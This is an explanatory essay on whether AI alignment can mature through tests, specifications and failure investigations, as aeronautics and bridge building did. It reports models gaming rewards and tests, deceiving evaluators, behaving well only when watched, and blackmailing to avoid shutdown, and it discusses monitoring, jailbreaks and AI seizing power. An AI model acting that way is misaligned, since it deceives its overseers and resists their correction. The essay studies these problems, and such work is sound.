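# How Engineering Disciplines Matured Through Design Data and Failure Investigations, and Whether AI Alignment Can Do the Same

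## Engineering knowledge, scientific theory and the alignment of AI

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Some researchers think that to become dependable, the field first needs a scientific theory of AI systems. Others look to aeronautics and structural engineering. Engineers in those fields used systematic tests, written requirements and investigations of failures to learn how to build aircraft and bridges that people trust, often before anyone had a complete theory of why they worked.

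Alignment is narrower than AI safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI, including company procedures and regulation. Within that effort, "alignment" is the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of a highly capable system acceptably compatible with human values, even in the worst case and in conditions unlike those of its training.

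### A reward for playfulness, and what came of it

Developers do not write a language model's behaviour line by line. They train it. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the company gives the model a prompt, scores the responses against a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model so that responses of the high-scoring kind become more likely. A reward signal only stands in for what the developers want, and the two can come apart. (The article is an account of one such case, an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, probably in part because the company had started to reward answers that got a thumbs-up.)

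A less serious case shows the mechanism better because the company traced almost all of it. In November 2025, after users complained that a new model was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI's staff checked its verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company had trained the model for an optional "Nerdy" personality, using a reward for a playful, nerdy style. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", nearly eighty times as many per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT. When staff compared answers to the same problem with and without creature words such as "goblin", the Nerdy reward tended to score the versions with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

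The reward used to train OpenAI's Nerdy personality favoured mentions of goblins, although nobody had asked for them. As goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop, in which rewarded answers that mentioned goblins ended up among the examples used for later training. The company withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. Its next model was already in training by then and also tended to mention goblins, so staff added an instruction to the company's coding tool to limit the mentions.

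The model's habit of mentioning goblins was harmless, but alignment researchers worry about roughly the same sequence producing a habit that matters more and is harder to spot. The episode also lends some support to the engineers' approach, since OpenAI found the cause by counting and comparing, without a general theory of how trained models generalise. With such a theory, OpenAI would have had advance warning of the problem.

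### What "preparadigmatic" means

Researchers who want the theory first often describe alignment as preparadigmatic. The term comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, author of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm is a concrete scientific achievement, with its laws, applications and instruments, that wins researchers over from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to work on. Newton's *Opticks* provided one for the study of light. A preparadigmatic field has no such achievement yet, and its researchers do not share a set of problems, methods and standards of proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, they spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals with other schools.

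Kuhn's best example is electricity in the early eighteenth century. One school treated attraction and the charge produced by rubbing as basic, and put off studying conduction. Another thought repulsion was just as basic as attraction. A third described electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. Without an agreed theory, nobody could tell which facts mattered. For example, bits of chaff fly to a rubbed glass rod and then bounce off it, but almost no early accounts mention the bounce, because it seemed to be mechanical rather than electrical. Because they thought of electricity as a fluid, several members of the third school tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the argument that did most to persuade the field to accept his theory, even though the theory could not explain why two negatively charged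 bodies repel each other. So a field can leave the preparadigmatic stage with a paradigm that is far from a complete theory.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, applied the idea to his own field in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He quoted Kuhn's remark that each writer on optics before Newton had to rebuild the field from its foundations, and thought it fitted alignment very well. He wrote that researchers lacked the answers and, worse, "the right frames for thinking about the problems". He also called alignment largely a problem that had not happened yet, involving technology that did not yet exist. That description is now dated because developers have plenty of misbehaving systems to study, but the complaint about frames has held up better. In *The Plan*, also from 2021, Wentworth expected a workable paradigm within about five years,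 or by about 2026. His 2025 update reports some mathematical progress and describes the next step as wide open.

Is the label right? Partly. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explainer from the research group Dovetail, accepts it on the ground that researchers have no generally agreed concepts, theories and methods, but adds that they do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) goes further and speaks of an existing "AI Safety paradigm", built on five problems that an earlier paper had set out:

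- negative side effects
- reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend
- oversight of systems whose work people cannot easily check
- safe exploration
- robustness when conditions differ from those in training

Alignment researchers share a list of problems, which Kuhn's early electricians did not. They do not yet share a standard of proof, and the label fits better in that respect. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations at some length. The evidence is thin, since it comes from ten papers and a single coder. Navaie puts the upper bound for the rate of independent checking at 27.8%, but even that would be low for a field that hopes to vouch for the safety of AI systems.

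*Disagreements about alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment does not follow the standard scientific method. It concludes that researchers may never agree on which programmes could align a system with general, human-level abilities unless they deliberately work towards agreement.

In the sciences, according to Kuhn, specialist journals and societies have usually arrived along with a field's first paradigm. He exempted medicine, technology and law from this pattern because they exist mainly to meet an outside need. Alignment researchers want to understand something, but most of them also want an artefact that works. It is an open question whether the right comparison for them is optics before Newton or the work of people who built things.

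### A theory, a formula and a table

Builders use several kinds of knowledge that are easy to group together as "theory". The example of a wooden beam is enough to show how they differ.

A unifying theory is a small set of principles from which the behaviour of a class of systems can be derived. Elasticity is the unifying theory for beams and other solids that spring back when unloaded. It assumes that the forces on every small piece of the material balance, and that each piece deforms in proportion to the force on it. These assumptions are enough in principle to calculate the stresses in an object of any shape, but the equations are hard to solve for most shapes, and for a long time few designers tried to solve them.

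What designers use instead is a partial theory, cut down to suit one kind of object. If one also assumes that flat cross-sections of the beam stay flat as it bends, the equations collapse into a line of algebra. For a rectangular beam of width b and depth d, resting on supports a distance L apart and carrying a load P in the middle, the greatest stress is

3PL / (2bd²)

A beam 100 millimetres wide and 200 deep, spanning 4 metres under a load of 10,000 newtons (roughly the weight of a tonne), has a maximum stress of 15 newtons per square millimetre. Doubling the depth cuts that to a quarter. A designer can learn a lot from this formula in an afternoon. It is accurate for long, slender beams but not for short, deep ones.

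Neither the theory nor the formula gives the stress at which oak breaks, so someone has to measure it by breaking many pieces of oak. The resulting table of strengths is design data, meaning measurements organised so that a designer can use them for something not yet built. If the table gives 45 for this timber, the beam above has a margin of three.

Testers calculate the stress in the table by putting the breaking load into the formula, which assumes that wood deforms in proportion to the load. Wood close to breaking no longer does, so the calculated stress differs from the actual stress in the wood. Designers can still use the table for beams like those tested, because the error is about the same in both. Large timbers, which have more knots and flaws, break at lower calculated stresses than small clean samples. A designer who sizes a large beam from tests on small ones has left the tested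 range, meaning the sizes, loads and conditions over which someone has checked the rule, and the table doesn't show this.

*AI and World Models* (2026) describes established engineering practice as using a tractable theory of each device, together with tests, to show that the device is safe. Even Wentworth, who wants theory first, would spend much of the effort on experiments. In *The Plan*, he compares this work to the step from castles to skyscrapers, which came from loading columns and beams under controlled conditions rather than building taller towers. He worries that nobody yet knows how to divide alignment into parts that could be tested this way.

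A requirement is a stated, checkable condition that a design must meet. For example, a beam must carry 10,000 newtons at mid-span and sag by no more than 20 millimetres. A specification is a set of requirements. A code is a published set of design rules that a profession or regulator expects designers to follow, such as which formula or table to use and how much margin to leave.

AI models do not fit this pattern well. *Developing a Grounded View of AI* (2025) describes how engineers normally design an artefact to meet its specification, following practices that earlier generations built up. The developers of a large AI model find out much of what it can do after they have trained it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives this reversal as one reason why traditional safety assurance does not carry over directly. "Be playful" was never a requirement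 in the sense a beam builder would use, and OpenAI's reward was a stand-in for one. A test score for a finished model becomes design data only if it helps somebody predict what the next model will do.

### From 1850 to 1960

In 1850 nobody had flown a powered aeroplane, and builders of iron railway bridges relied on inherited proportions, trial loads and a modest amount of calculation. By 1960 jet airliners made scheduled flights across the Atlantic, and the longest suspension bridges spanned more than a kilometre. Engineers by then also had reports of long series of tests on models and parts, specifications telling manufacturers what an aircraft had to do, the findings of formal accident inquiries, and design codes that they took some professional risk in ignoring. Those documents, together with engineers' own accounts of the judgement they could not write down, are the best evidence of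 how aviation and bridge building became dependable. They also record collapses and crashes, some of which happened after the rules were in place.

### The question

Can a field become dependable without a unifying theory, and if so, under what conditions?

"Dependable" here means that practitioners can predict how their products will behave over a stated range of uses, and are right often enough for what is at stake. Designers of commercial aircraft, for example, aim to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. Navaie cites this figure but declines to apply it to alignment, which has no long accident record to calculate from, no settled list of ways to fail, and systems that keep changing. Navaie does adopt aviation's principle that the evidence should be stronger where failure would be worse or harder to undo.

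There are three main answers to whether AI alignment can mature as engineering disciplines did. The first is that it can, mostly through tests, standards and corrected failures, a view that draws on the historian Walter Vincenti's account of what engineers know. The second is that alignment needs a deeper understanding first, because without it nobody can tell which tests to run. The third is that safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and machines, so neither better tests nor a better theory of the model would be enough. This view comes from systems safety, which *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes as starting from the losses people want to avoid and working out how the system might lead to them.

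They part on four points, and the engineering record bears on each.

If people built good steam engines before they understood heat, and the Wright brothers flew before anyone had an adequate theory of wings, AI alignment may not have to wait for an adequate theory either. How well these examples support that conclusion depends on how much science the inventors had.

Test results may also not carry over to new conditions, just as results from the small oak samples did not carry over to the big beam. Alignment has the added difficulty that an advanced model may, as Navaie warns, hide unsafe behaviour during a test. A pass would then be weak or even misleading evidence of safety.

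They also disagree about whether vague aims can be specified. People want an AI model to be helpful and honest, much as pilots once wanted an aeroplane that was pleasant to fly. Somebody has to turn such a wish into a condition that an inspector can check without losing what people wanted, and the goblins are an example of doing this badly.

The last question is whether people can learn from failures in time. *Unsafe at any AUC* repeats the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood", meaning that rules tend to follow deaths. This is a grim way to learn, but it works if everyone else survives each accident and the next design can wait for the findings. OpenAI went ahead with its next model without waiting for the goblin inquiry. Navaie also points out that nobody can ethically test a system to destruction if the test might destroy a civilisation.

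## The case that alignment can mature through tests, standards and corrected failures

In the 1940s, before he became a historian of technology, Walter Vincenti (1917–2019) helped build an early supersonic wind tunnel at the US government's Ames Aeronautical Laboratory in California. He and his colleagues turned its readings into results that aircraft makers could use. As a historian, he argued that engineers produce knowledge of their own rather than simply applying what scientists have discovered. *Walter G. Vincenti* (Corn, 2026) traces this view to his work on the tunnel.

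Vincenti's first historical book, written with the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, is about the Britannia Bridge, a railway bridge in mid-Victorian Wales. The bridge's engineers feared that the weight and vibration of trains would destroy a suspension bridge. Their leader, Robert Stephenson, proposed running the trains through two tubes of riveted iron plate, with unsupported spans of 450 feet. His team had to measure how thin-walled metal structures behave under load, which a physicist of the time would have had little reason to do. The results were later useful to designers of all-metal aircraft.

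*What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) extends the argument to five cases from aeronautics. In *What Engineers Know*, the philosopher Joseph Pitt (2001) picks out one of its simpler points, that anyone who defines technology as applied science has trouble explaining the pyramids and the Roman roads, whose builders had no science to apply. Vincenti accepted that engineers use science, but he thought they also need a great deal of knowledge that scientists don't supply.

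### Six kinds of knowledge

Vincenti sorted what designers know into six categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example from aircraft design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamental design concepts | How the device works, and the layout designers normally start from | Fixed wings provide lift, an engine provides thrust, and the tail goes at the back |
| Criteria and specifications | Which properties matter, with numbers attached | "Can use short runways" becomes a take-off run of at most 600 metres |
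| Theoretical tools | Mathematics, physical theories, approximations and concepts to think with | Working out a jet engine's thrust from the air going in and the gas coming out, without following what happens inside |
| Quantitative data | Measurements of how things are, and figures for how they should be | The strength of an aluminium sheet; a required safety factor of 1.5 |
| Practical considerations | Rules of thumb from making, using and repairing things | Leaving room for a mechanic's hand and spanner |
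| Design instrumentalities | Procedures, ways of thinking and judgement about how to design | Splitting the aeroplane into wing, fuselage and landing gear, and working on each partly on its own |

Theory is one of Vincenti's six categories of engineering knowledge. According to *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (Stacey, Eckert and colleagues, 2025), his "theoretical tools" range from pure mathematics to convenient assumptions that engineers use even though they may know them to be wrong. Vincenti also named seven activities that produce engineering knowledge, including transfer from science, invention, experiment and production. Someone who thinks alignment can mature in this way can therefore welcome any good theory that appears, and work on the other five categories in the meantime.

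It is unclear how far Vincenti's scheme applies outside aircraft. He found that science had contributed very little to what the engineers he studied knew, but de Vries points out in *The Nature of Technological Knowledge* that Vincenti had studied only one field. Vincenti thought the categories might be universal but admitted that the generalisation was risky.

*Software design knowledge and Vincenti's categories of engineering knowledge* (Guy Tremblay, 2001) sorted nineteen topics in software design into Vincenti's six categories and found that few belonged under criteria or quantitative data. For example, programmers could measure how tangled a program was, but they had no figure for how tangled it could get before it broke. Tremblay gave two reasons for the shortage. Other chapters of the guide he was working on covered requirements and quality, and software design might not yet be a mature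 field.

Tremblay's exercise suggests a way to judge the maturity of alignment without asking whether it has a theory. Alignment researchers have many procedures and a growing stock of practical lessons, such as the one OpenAI learned from its goblins. They have much less knowledge of how much of a given property is enough, or of how a given change in training will affect the next model.

Stacey and colleagues think the classification is incomplete because explicit, teachable methods fit none of its six categories. One such method is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how a design might fail, how likely and how serious each failure would be, and how they would detect it. If Stacey and colleagues are right, the case for the engineering view is slightly stronger, since a young field can borrow such methods long before it has its own data.

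### How tests replace crashes

Vincenti also took an account of how engineers come to know these things from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued that all genuine gains in knowledge come from "blind variation and selective retention". McCarty (2003), in *the blind man's knowing*, explains that "blind" means the people exploring have inadequate guidance about where to look, not that their choices are random. Engineers vary a design, the variants that don't work are eliminated, and the rest become the starting point for the next round.

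The crudest way to eliminate bad designs is to build them and see which fail in use. Cziko's *Cultural Knowledge as the Evolution of Tradition, Technology, and Science* retells Vincenti's example of the French aeroplane builders of 1901 to 1908, who built one full-sized machine after another and tried to fly each of them, usually with disastrous results. They lost a great deal of time and money in each crash and learned little about what to change.

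Vincenti called a test that stands in for real use a vicarious trial. Some vicarious trials are experiments, such as putting a model wing in a wind tunnel. Others are calculations, which use scientific theory to test a design on paper. The Wright brothers could test and discard many small models in the time their French rivals took to build and launch one aeroplane. Vincenti's studies of propellers and wings describe in more detail how such tests replaced trials in real use.

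Vincenti argued that more reliable tests also let engineers try variations more freely, without knowing where they will lead, because the tests weed out bad designs. A designer with a good computer model can try a hundred odd ideas, because the bad ones waste almost no time or money.

All of this depends on the same designs failing in the test as would fail in real use. Otherwise, engineers will get better at producing designs that pass the test, whether or not they work. Reinforcement learning is also a process of variation and selection, with the reward as the test, and it can go wrong in the same way. For example, OpenAI's reward for playfulness selected for mentions of goblins.

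An example from outside aeronautics shows the process working. In 1967 Else Kooi, a chemist at the Dutch company Philips, discovered by accident that a film of silicon nitride stops the silicon underneath it from oxidising. He saw that this could be used to make flatter, better insulated microchips. De Vries recounts that some of the devices then leaked current, which put white spots on television pictures, because the corners of the structures had cracked. Kooi made the fault worse by oxidising samples more severely than production required, and found that growing oxide was prising up the edge of the film. Adding a thin layer underneath reduced the damage. Another defect, a ridge that his assistant named the "bird's beak", took several years to remove. Kooi knew a lot of chemistry, but he had no theory from which he could have predicted these faults.

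### Pitt's cookbook

Pitt goes further than Vincenti and argues that engineering knowledge is more reliable than scientific knowledge. He starts from a pragmatic account in which an individual's claim becomes knowledge when the relevant community endorses it by agreed standards, and the final test is successful action. He argues that scientific claims get their meaning from theories, so when a theory is rejected, much of what people thought they knew is lost too. Engineers' solutions go into reference books, where engineers in other fields or countries can find and use them. Pitt thinks such books are valuable, though some people dismiss relying on them as "cookbook engineering".

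He largely agrees with Vincenti, but extends a definition of engineering that Vincenti had borrowed so that it covers changing the social world as well as the physical one. He also discusses Larry Bucciarelli's claim that engineers follow no single design process, which he treats as a more complicated version of Vincenti's account.

Pitt puts too much trust in cookbook knowledge. He says a book of stress calculations works anywhere, "as long as you factor in the appropriate contingencies", but meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. The strength table for small pieces of oak was sound, yet it would still mislead someone building with large timbers. Pitt also says that engineers know how to do a job mainly because they know what the job is. Alignment researchers often don't know what the job is, or at least can't yet write it down.

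His standard is still useful for alignment. If a claim becomes knowledge only when a community has checked it, Navaie's small sample of papers suggests that most alignment results do not yet qualify.

### The same argument about AI

Joshua Achiam, who later led OpenAI's mission alignment team and then became its chief futurist, wrote in 2021 that adopting the safety practices common in other engineering professions would be enough to "get there". He counted himself among those who worry about existential risk, and thought that rejecting those practices wholesale was one of the dumbest mistakes very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he added that the most important thing the field could do was to "actually write a damn specification", by which he meant hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviours and acceptable error tolerances for each area of use.

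Byrnes preserves these remarks in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* and replies that nobody could write such a document for an AI able to found and run companies by itself. For current systems, developers have moved some way towards what Achiam wanted. OpenAI now publishes a Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its "formal framework for model behavior". The Model Spec is an attempt to supply what Vincenti calls criteria and specifications.

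Other researchers put more weight on testing and correction. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, was getting nervous in early 2025, when models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests and deceiving people in evaluations. By the time he wrote *Alignment is not solved*, after that year's results, he was more optimistic than ever. Boaz Barak (2026), in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, doubts that alignment depends on one clever idea and expects progress to take "multiple iterations of empirical experiments".

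Their argument needs three premises:

1. Developers can see failures, in tests or in limited use, before those failures do damage that nobody can undo.
2. Corrections accumulate. A fix works, it goes on working, and the next team inherits it.
3. Systems change gradually enough for the lessons of one to carry over to the next.

If all three hold, developers can repeat the cycle and make their systems steadily more dependable without first finding a unifying theory.

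There is decent evidence for the first premise, at least for today's models. Anthropic's researchers use automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to draw the model under test into misbehaving and another judges the outcome. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best measure available. A model that recognises the audit could behave well only while it is being tested. When Anthropic removed training data that was making one model more aware of being tested, the model became less aware and also less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, one would expect the model to have appeared more misaligned. Leike concludes that the effect of test awareness is real but fairly small, and says he can speak only for Anthropic's models. Barak adds that developers can use some models to monitor others because models show no very significant scheming. If models did start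 to scheme significantly, he thinks it would be hard even to measure alignment.

Leike's best example for the second premise is a set of scenarios in which models acted against the people they worked for, for instance by blackmailing someone to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic made some training data to address this, and starting with a model released in September 2025, the rate of such behavior in its tests fell to roughly zero and stayed there. Audit scores also improved across three rounds of models in six months. The team was using the audits to decide what to fix, so some of this may only reflect models getting better at the audits, though Leike says other tests and users' impressions are consistent with the scores. Evan Hubinger, a less hopeful colleague at Anthropic, also writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are pretty well aligned. Barak thinks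 alignment is improving, but more slowly than the stakes are rising.

OpenAI has built its approach on the third premise. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive suddenly, and it held back an early model, GPT-2, partly as practice for that moment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* now describes AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, where developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one. Leike likewise expects many small improvements to lead to AI that can do alignment research as well as people. He wants to build such a system and make it trustworthy enough to work out how to align smarter ones. He admits that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce.

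The third premise, gradual change, matters most because the other two depend on it. If the next model were much better at hiding its failures, the first premise would no longer hold, because the model would have changed too much for the old tests to work. Gradual change is also the main reason to expect that a new kind of failure will first appear in a mild form, while people can still correct it.

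In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work unaided for long periods. It was more persistent than earlier models and misbehaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Better results on the new evaluations did lead to safer behaviour in use. The engineers' cycle worked much as it should, which supports the premise. But one change in the model's abilities had made the old tests inadequate, which counts against it, and the cycle worked because OpenAI had kept the first use small and watched it closely.

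Vincenti distinguishes between normal and radical design. In normal design, which is the subject of most of his account, engineers already know how the device works and roughly how they will arrange its parts. Radical design needs new concepts, and old data may not apply to it. The engineering view is strongest if each new AI model is a normal design. OpenAI doesn't assume this, and calls lessons from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future models.

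Developers could test the third premise. Before training a model, they could write down how often they expect it to misbehave in tests and in use, then compare the forecast with what happens. A series of accurate forecasts, including some made before a change in training method, would be much better evidence for the premise than a series of improving scores.

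## The case that alignment needs a deeper understanding first

Steven Byrnes worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. Some of his colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles, and others built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He has worked full time on AI alignment since then. In his 2026 essay, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he describes how those colleagues got things to work the first time. He thinks alignment researchers will have to do the same, and that at present they have no idea how. (He adds that he isn't really an expert, because his own job was early feasibility work.)

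### What the probe's engineers knew beforehand

Byrnes's colleagues knew exactly what each device was for. A sensor had to report a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise and drift. They also knew the temperatures, vibrations and radiation it would be exposed to. Their models predicted the performance of the whole device from the tolerances of its components, and covered the chance that a part would fail and what would happen if it did.

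The engineers tested the device mainly to check their models. They shook, spun, heated, froze and irradiated it, and compared many measurements with their predictions. Suppose a model predicts that a bracket will bend by two millimetres in the centrifuge, and it bends by three, which is still within the limit. The bracket has passed, but the engineers now know that their model leaves something out, and the omission might matter more in conditions they can't reproduce.

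The component worked on its first exposure to the solar corona, where nobody could test it beforehand. One success doesn't prove much, but it does show that engineers with good models can sometimes design for conditions beyond the range they have tested.

### A specification for a company founder

Byrnes explains his objection to Joshua Achiam's long specification by imagining an AI that could found Amazon and run it as it grew, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written a specification for running a cloud-computing business, because Bezos and his employees invented that business years later. Such an AI would be valuable because it did things its owners hadn't thought of.

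Byrnes argues that a specification can't just list what the AI must not do, such as break the law, because an AI that obeys the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is. He adds that if developers could make an AI obey the spirit of a list, they could write "Don't do bad things" and stop there. This second point is too quick, because even well-meaning people get a lot of use out of detailed laws, which tell them what others count as harm. But detailed laws don't make anyone well-meaning, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to engineer an AI that is.

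He still thinks the engineers' methods are the minimum needed. At some point AI systems will have a real opportunity to take power permanently, and they will have to behave well the first time, just as the solar probe had to work the first time. He guesses that the specification and tests would then cover an AI's motives or disposition rather than its actions.

A reader who had developed critical systems for human spaceflight asked whether Anthropic's constitution for its models was a step in that direction. The constitution could help with the first item on Byrnes's list, a known purpose. Developers would still need a model that predicts whether their training will produce the disposition they have described, and whether that disposition will last in conditions the AI has never encountered.

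### Failures that allow no second attempt

Developers may not avoid all this by improving AI gradually and correcting each system before they build the next. Byrnes compares that plan to testing a nuclear weapon that might ignite the atmosphere. Setting off a bomb with a tenth of the yield, and then one with a fifth, doesn't help if ignition happens only above some threshold, because the early tests give no warning of it.

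The comparison is unfair to AI developers in one respect, because today's models misbehave in small ways that developers can learn from, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, whereas small bombs don't ignite small patches of air. The comparison fits better for an AI that would seize power if it could, because such an AI has little reason to try before it can succeed.

Other alignment researchers say the difficulty is that they have to solve some problems before those problems appear, so experiments on current models bear on those future problems only by analogy. They can still use experiments, but they have to argue that each analogy holds, and they need other methods as well. One comes from theoretical computer science, where people show that a problem is hard by showing that an easier version of it is hard.

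Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reach the bleakest conclusion in their 2025 book about superintelligence (AI that is smarter and more capable than people), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A largely sympathetic *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong explains that the title's claim applies to superintelligence built with anything close to current techniques, in anything like present conditions. The reviewer would say only that everyone "probably" dies.

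On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained why an AI's good behaviour now might not last. Humans evolved a taste for sugary and fatty food, which led them to eat healthily until they invented foods like Oreos. The gap between what they liked and what was good for them had always existed, but it did little harm until technology gave them more options.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, takes examples from spaceflight and war, including the loss of the Viking 1 lander. Its engineers had planned for mistakes by letting it receive new software by radio from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never heard from the lander again. An error can therefore break the means of correcting errors. This matters for AI because people can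 retrain or switch off a system only while they still control it.

NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which collected in the pipes during eleven months of flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers on the ground. Mars Observer is therefore also a difficult case for Byrnes, because NASA lost it despite having good models.

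Yudkowsky says he never thought that people could align a superintelligence by theory alone, and that mathematics can't prove an AI safe even in principle. He thinks understanding is necessary but not enough, and that competent engineers also know which projects to refuse. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that stops ageing would refuse, because nobody has a good enough theory of what the finished virus would look like. Yudkowsky thinks people understand ageing much better than they understand what happens inside a language model.

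He also argues that safe tests differ from the dangerous case because they are safe. You can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, because they can tell when stealing is worth it.

The discussion under *Irretrievability* quotes several researchers who had earlier objected to this line of argument. Paul Christiano expected experiments and trial and error to teach the field a lot. Sam Marks thought that AI systems might try to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had never denied people would learn something, and that what matters is whether they will learn enough.

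One participant pointed out that the disagreement is then about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to dangerous ones, and that the essay doesn't establish how much will. This is a fair criticism, and it applies equally to the optimists. Having only one attempt doesn't settle the odds either. Yudkowsky's example from war is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that failed to save France in 1940, but another participant noted that Germany also had only one attempt, and its plan worked. According to a critical review in Lawfare, the book likewise leaves open how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

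### Narrow tasks, growing specifications and unreliable parts

Several people who replied to Byrnes thought he was asking too much of engineering. One suggested aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a single response from a language model resist certain kinds of hack 99.99% of the time. Vehicle engineers do useful work even though they don't solve every problem that cars cause.

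Byrnes answered that this was like engineering a car for a warm, dry, indoor track at under ten kilometres an hour. The car might work 99.99% of the time there, but only 10% of the time, or never, at high speed in cold rain. He distinguishes reliability, which means doing a particular thing in a particular situation, from robustness, which means continuing to work when the situation changes. He is willing to believe that language models can become very reliable, but he doubts that they are robust, because after years of work nobody has made one that users can't "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its rules.

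Another reader pointed out that AI companies' specifications already cover everything from requests for bioweapons to medical advice, and that they grow as the models improve. People who distrust abstract arguments about future AI will expect this approach to keep working. Byrnes expects that the AI he worries about won't be a language model, partly because language models don't keep learning as people do. If he is right, success with today's specifications is weak evidence about that AI. If a successor to today's models ends up running companies, that success will be stronger evidence, though he thinks the problem of new conditions would remain.

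A third reply, from someone who builds reliable computer systems, was that if 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre are aligned, the job starts to resemble making a dependable machine out of undependable parts, or a dependable institution out of undependable people. If three AIs check every action, and each independently misses a bad one once in a thousand times, all three will miss it once in a billion. But copies of one model have had the same training, so a trick that fools one may well fool the others, in which case three are hardly better than one. Redundancy therefore helps much less with a flaw that every copy shares, which is the kind Byrnes fears, than with occasional lapses.

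Anton Troynikov would apply reliability engineering to the things people do understand, such as the computing power and electricity that an AI uses. Engineers could build a very dependable switch that cuts the power to a data centre. That seems worth doing whether or not alignment needs a deeper theory first, but the switch would only help if someone knew when to use it and the AI was still running in that data centre.

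### What the theory would have to predict

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives an example of why training data can't settle whether a model has learned to be safe. In the example, a response is "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition held throughout training, every safe response in the data was also saferous, so the data can't show whether the model learned to give safe responses or saferous ones. According to the paper, most jailbreaks work by changing such a condition.

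Taken by itself, the example would also cast doubt on building with oak, since tests can't rule out that oak is strong only until next Tuesday. Builders can dismiss that possibility because they know enough about wood. To have a comparable reason to dismiss "saferous", alignment researchers need to know which of the many patterns that fit the data a model will learn.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a theory that would provide the understanding alignment needs. It would predict, from how developers trained an AI, what the AI will in effect pursue, but nobody has such a theory.

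### How far theories of learning have got

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of how neural networks learn is emerging, and they call it "learning mechanics". They concede that theory still plays little part in the daily work of building models.

Their best example is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes a model. In networks set up the standard way, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a value tuned on a small model is wrong for a large one. A builder who sizes a big beam from small pieces of oak makes the same mistake. Theorists worked out what happens to training as width grows towards infinity, and found a way of scaling the settings so that the best learning rate hardly changes. The theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at realistic widths, but developers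 can now tune a small model cheaply and use the result as design data for a large one.

Progress is less consistent elsewhere. A model's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve, called a power law, as developers add data, computing power or parameters. Nobody can yet reliably predict from first principles how steep the curve will be.

Singular learning theory bears more directly on which pattern a model picks up. Take a model with two parameters, a and b, whose error is a²b². The error is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross. If the error were a² + b², only a single point would be perfect, and far fewer settings would come close. For a learner that follows Bayes's rule exactly, the mathematician Watanabe proved that the penalty for complexity grows with the number of examples, n, roughly as

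λ log n

where λ is smaller when nearly perfect settings are more plentiful. It is 1/2 for the cross and 1 for the point. Such a learner therefore favours solutions with a lot of room around them. Developers train real networks by a different method, gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in whatever direction reduces the error. Levine calls it a central open question whether that method favours the same solutions.

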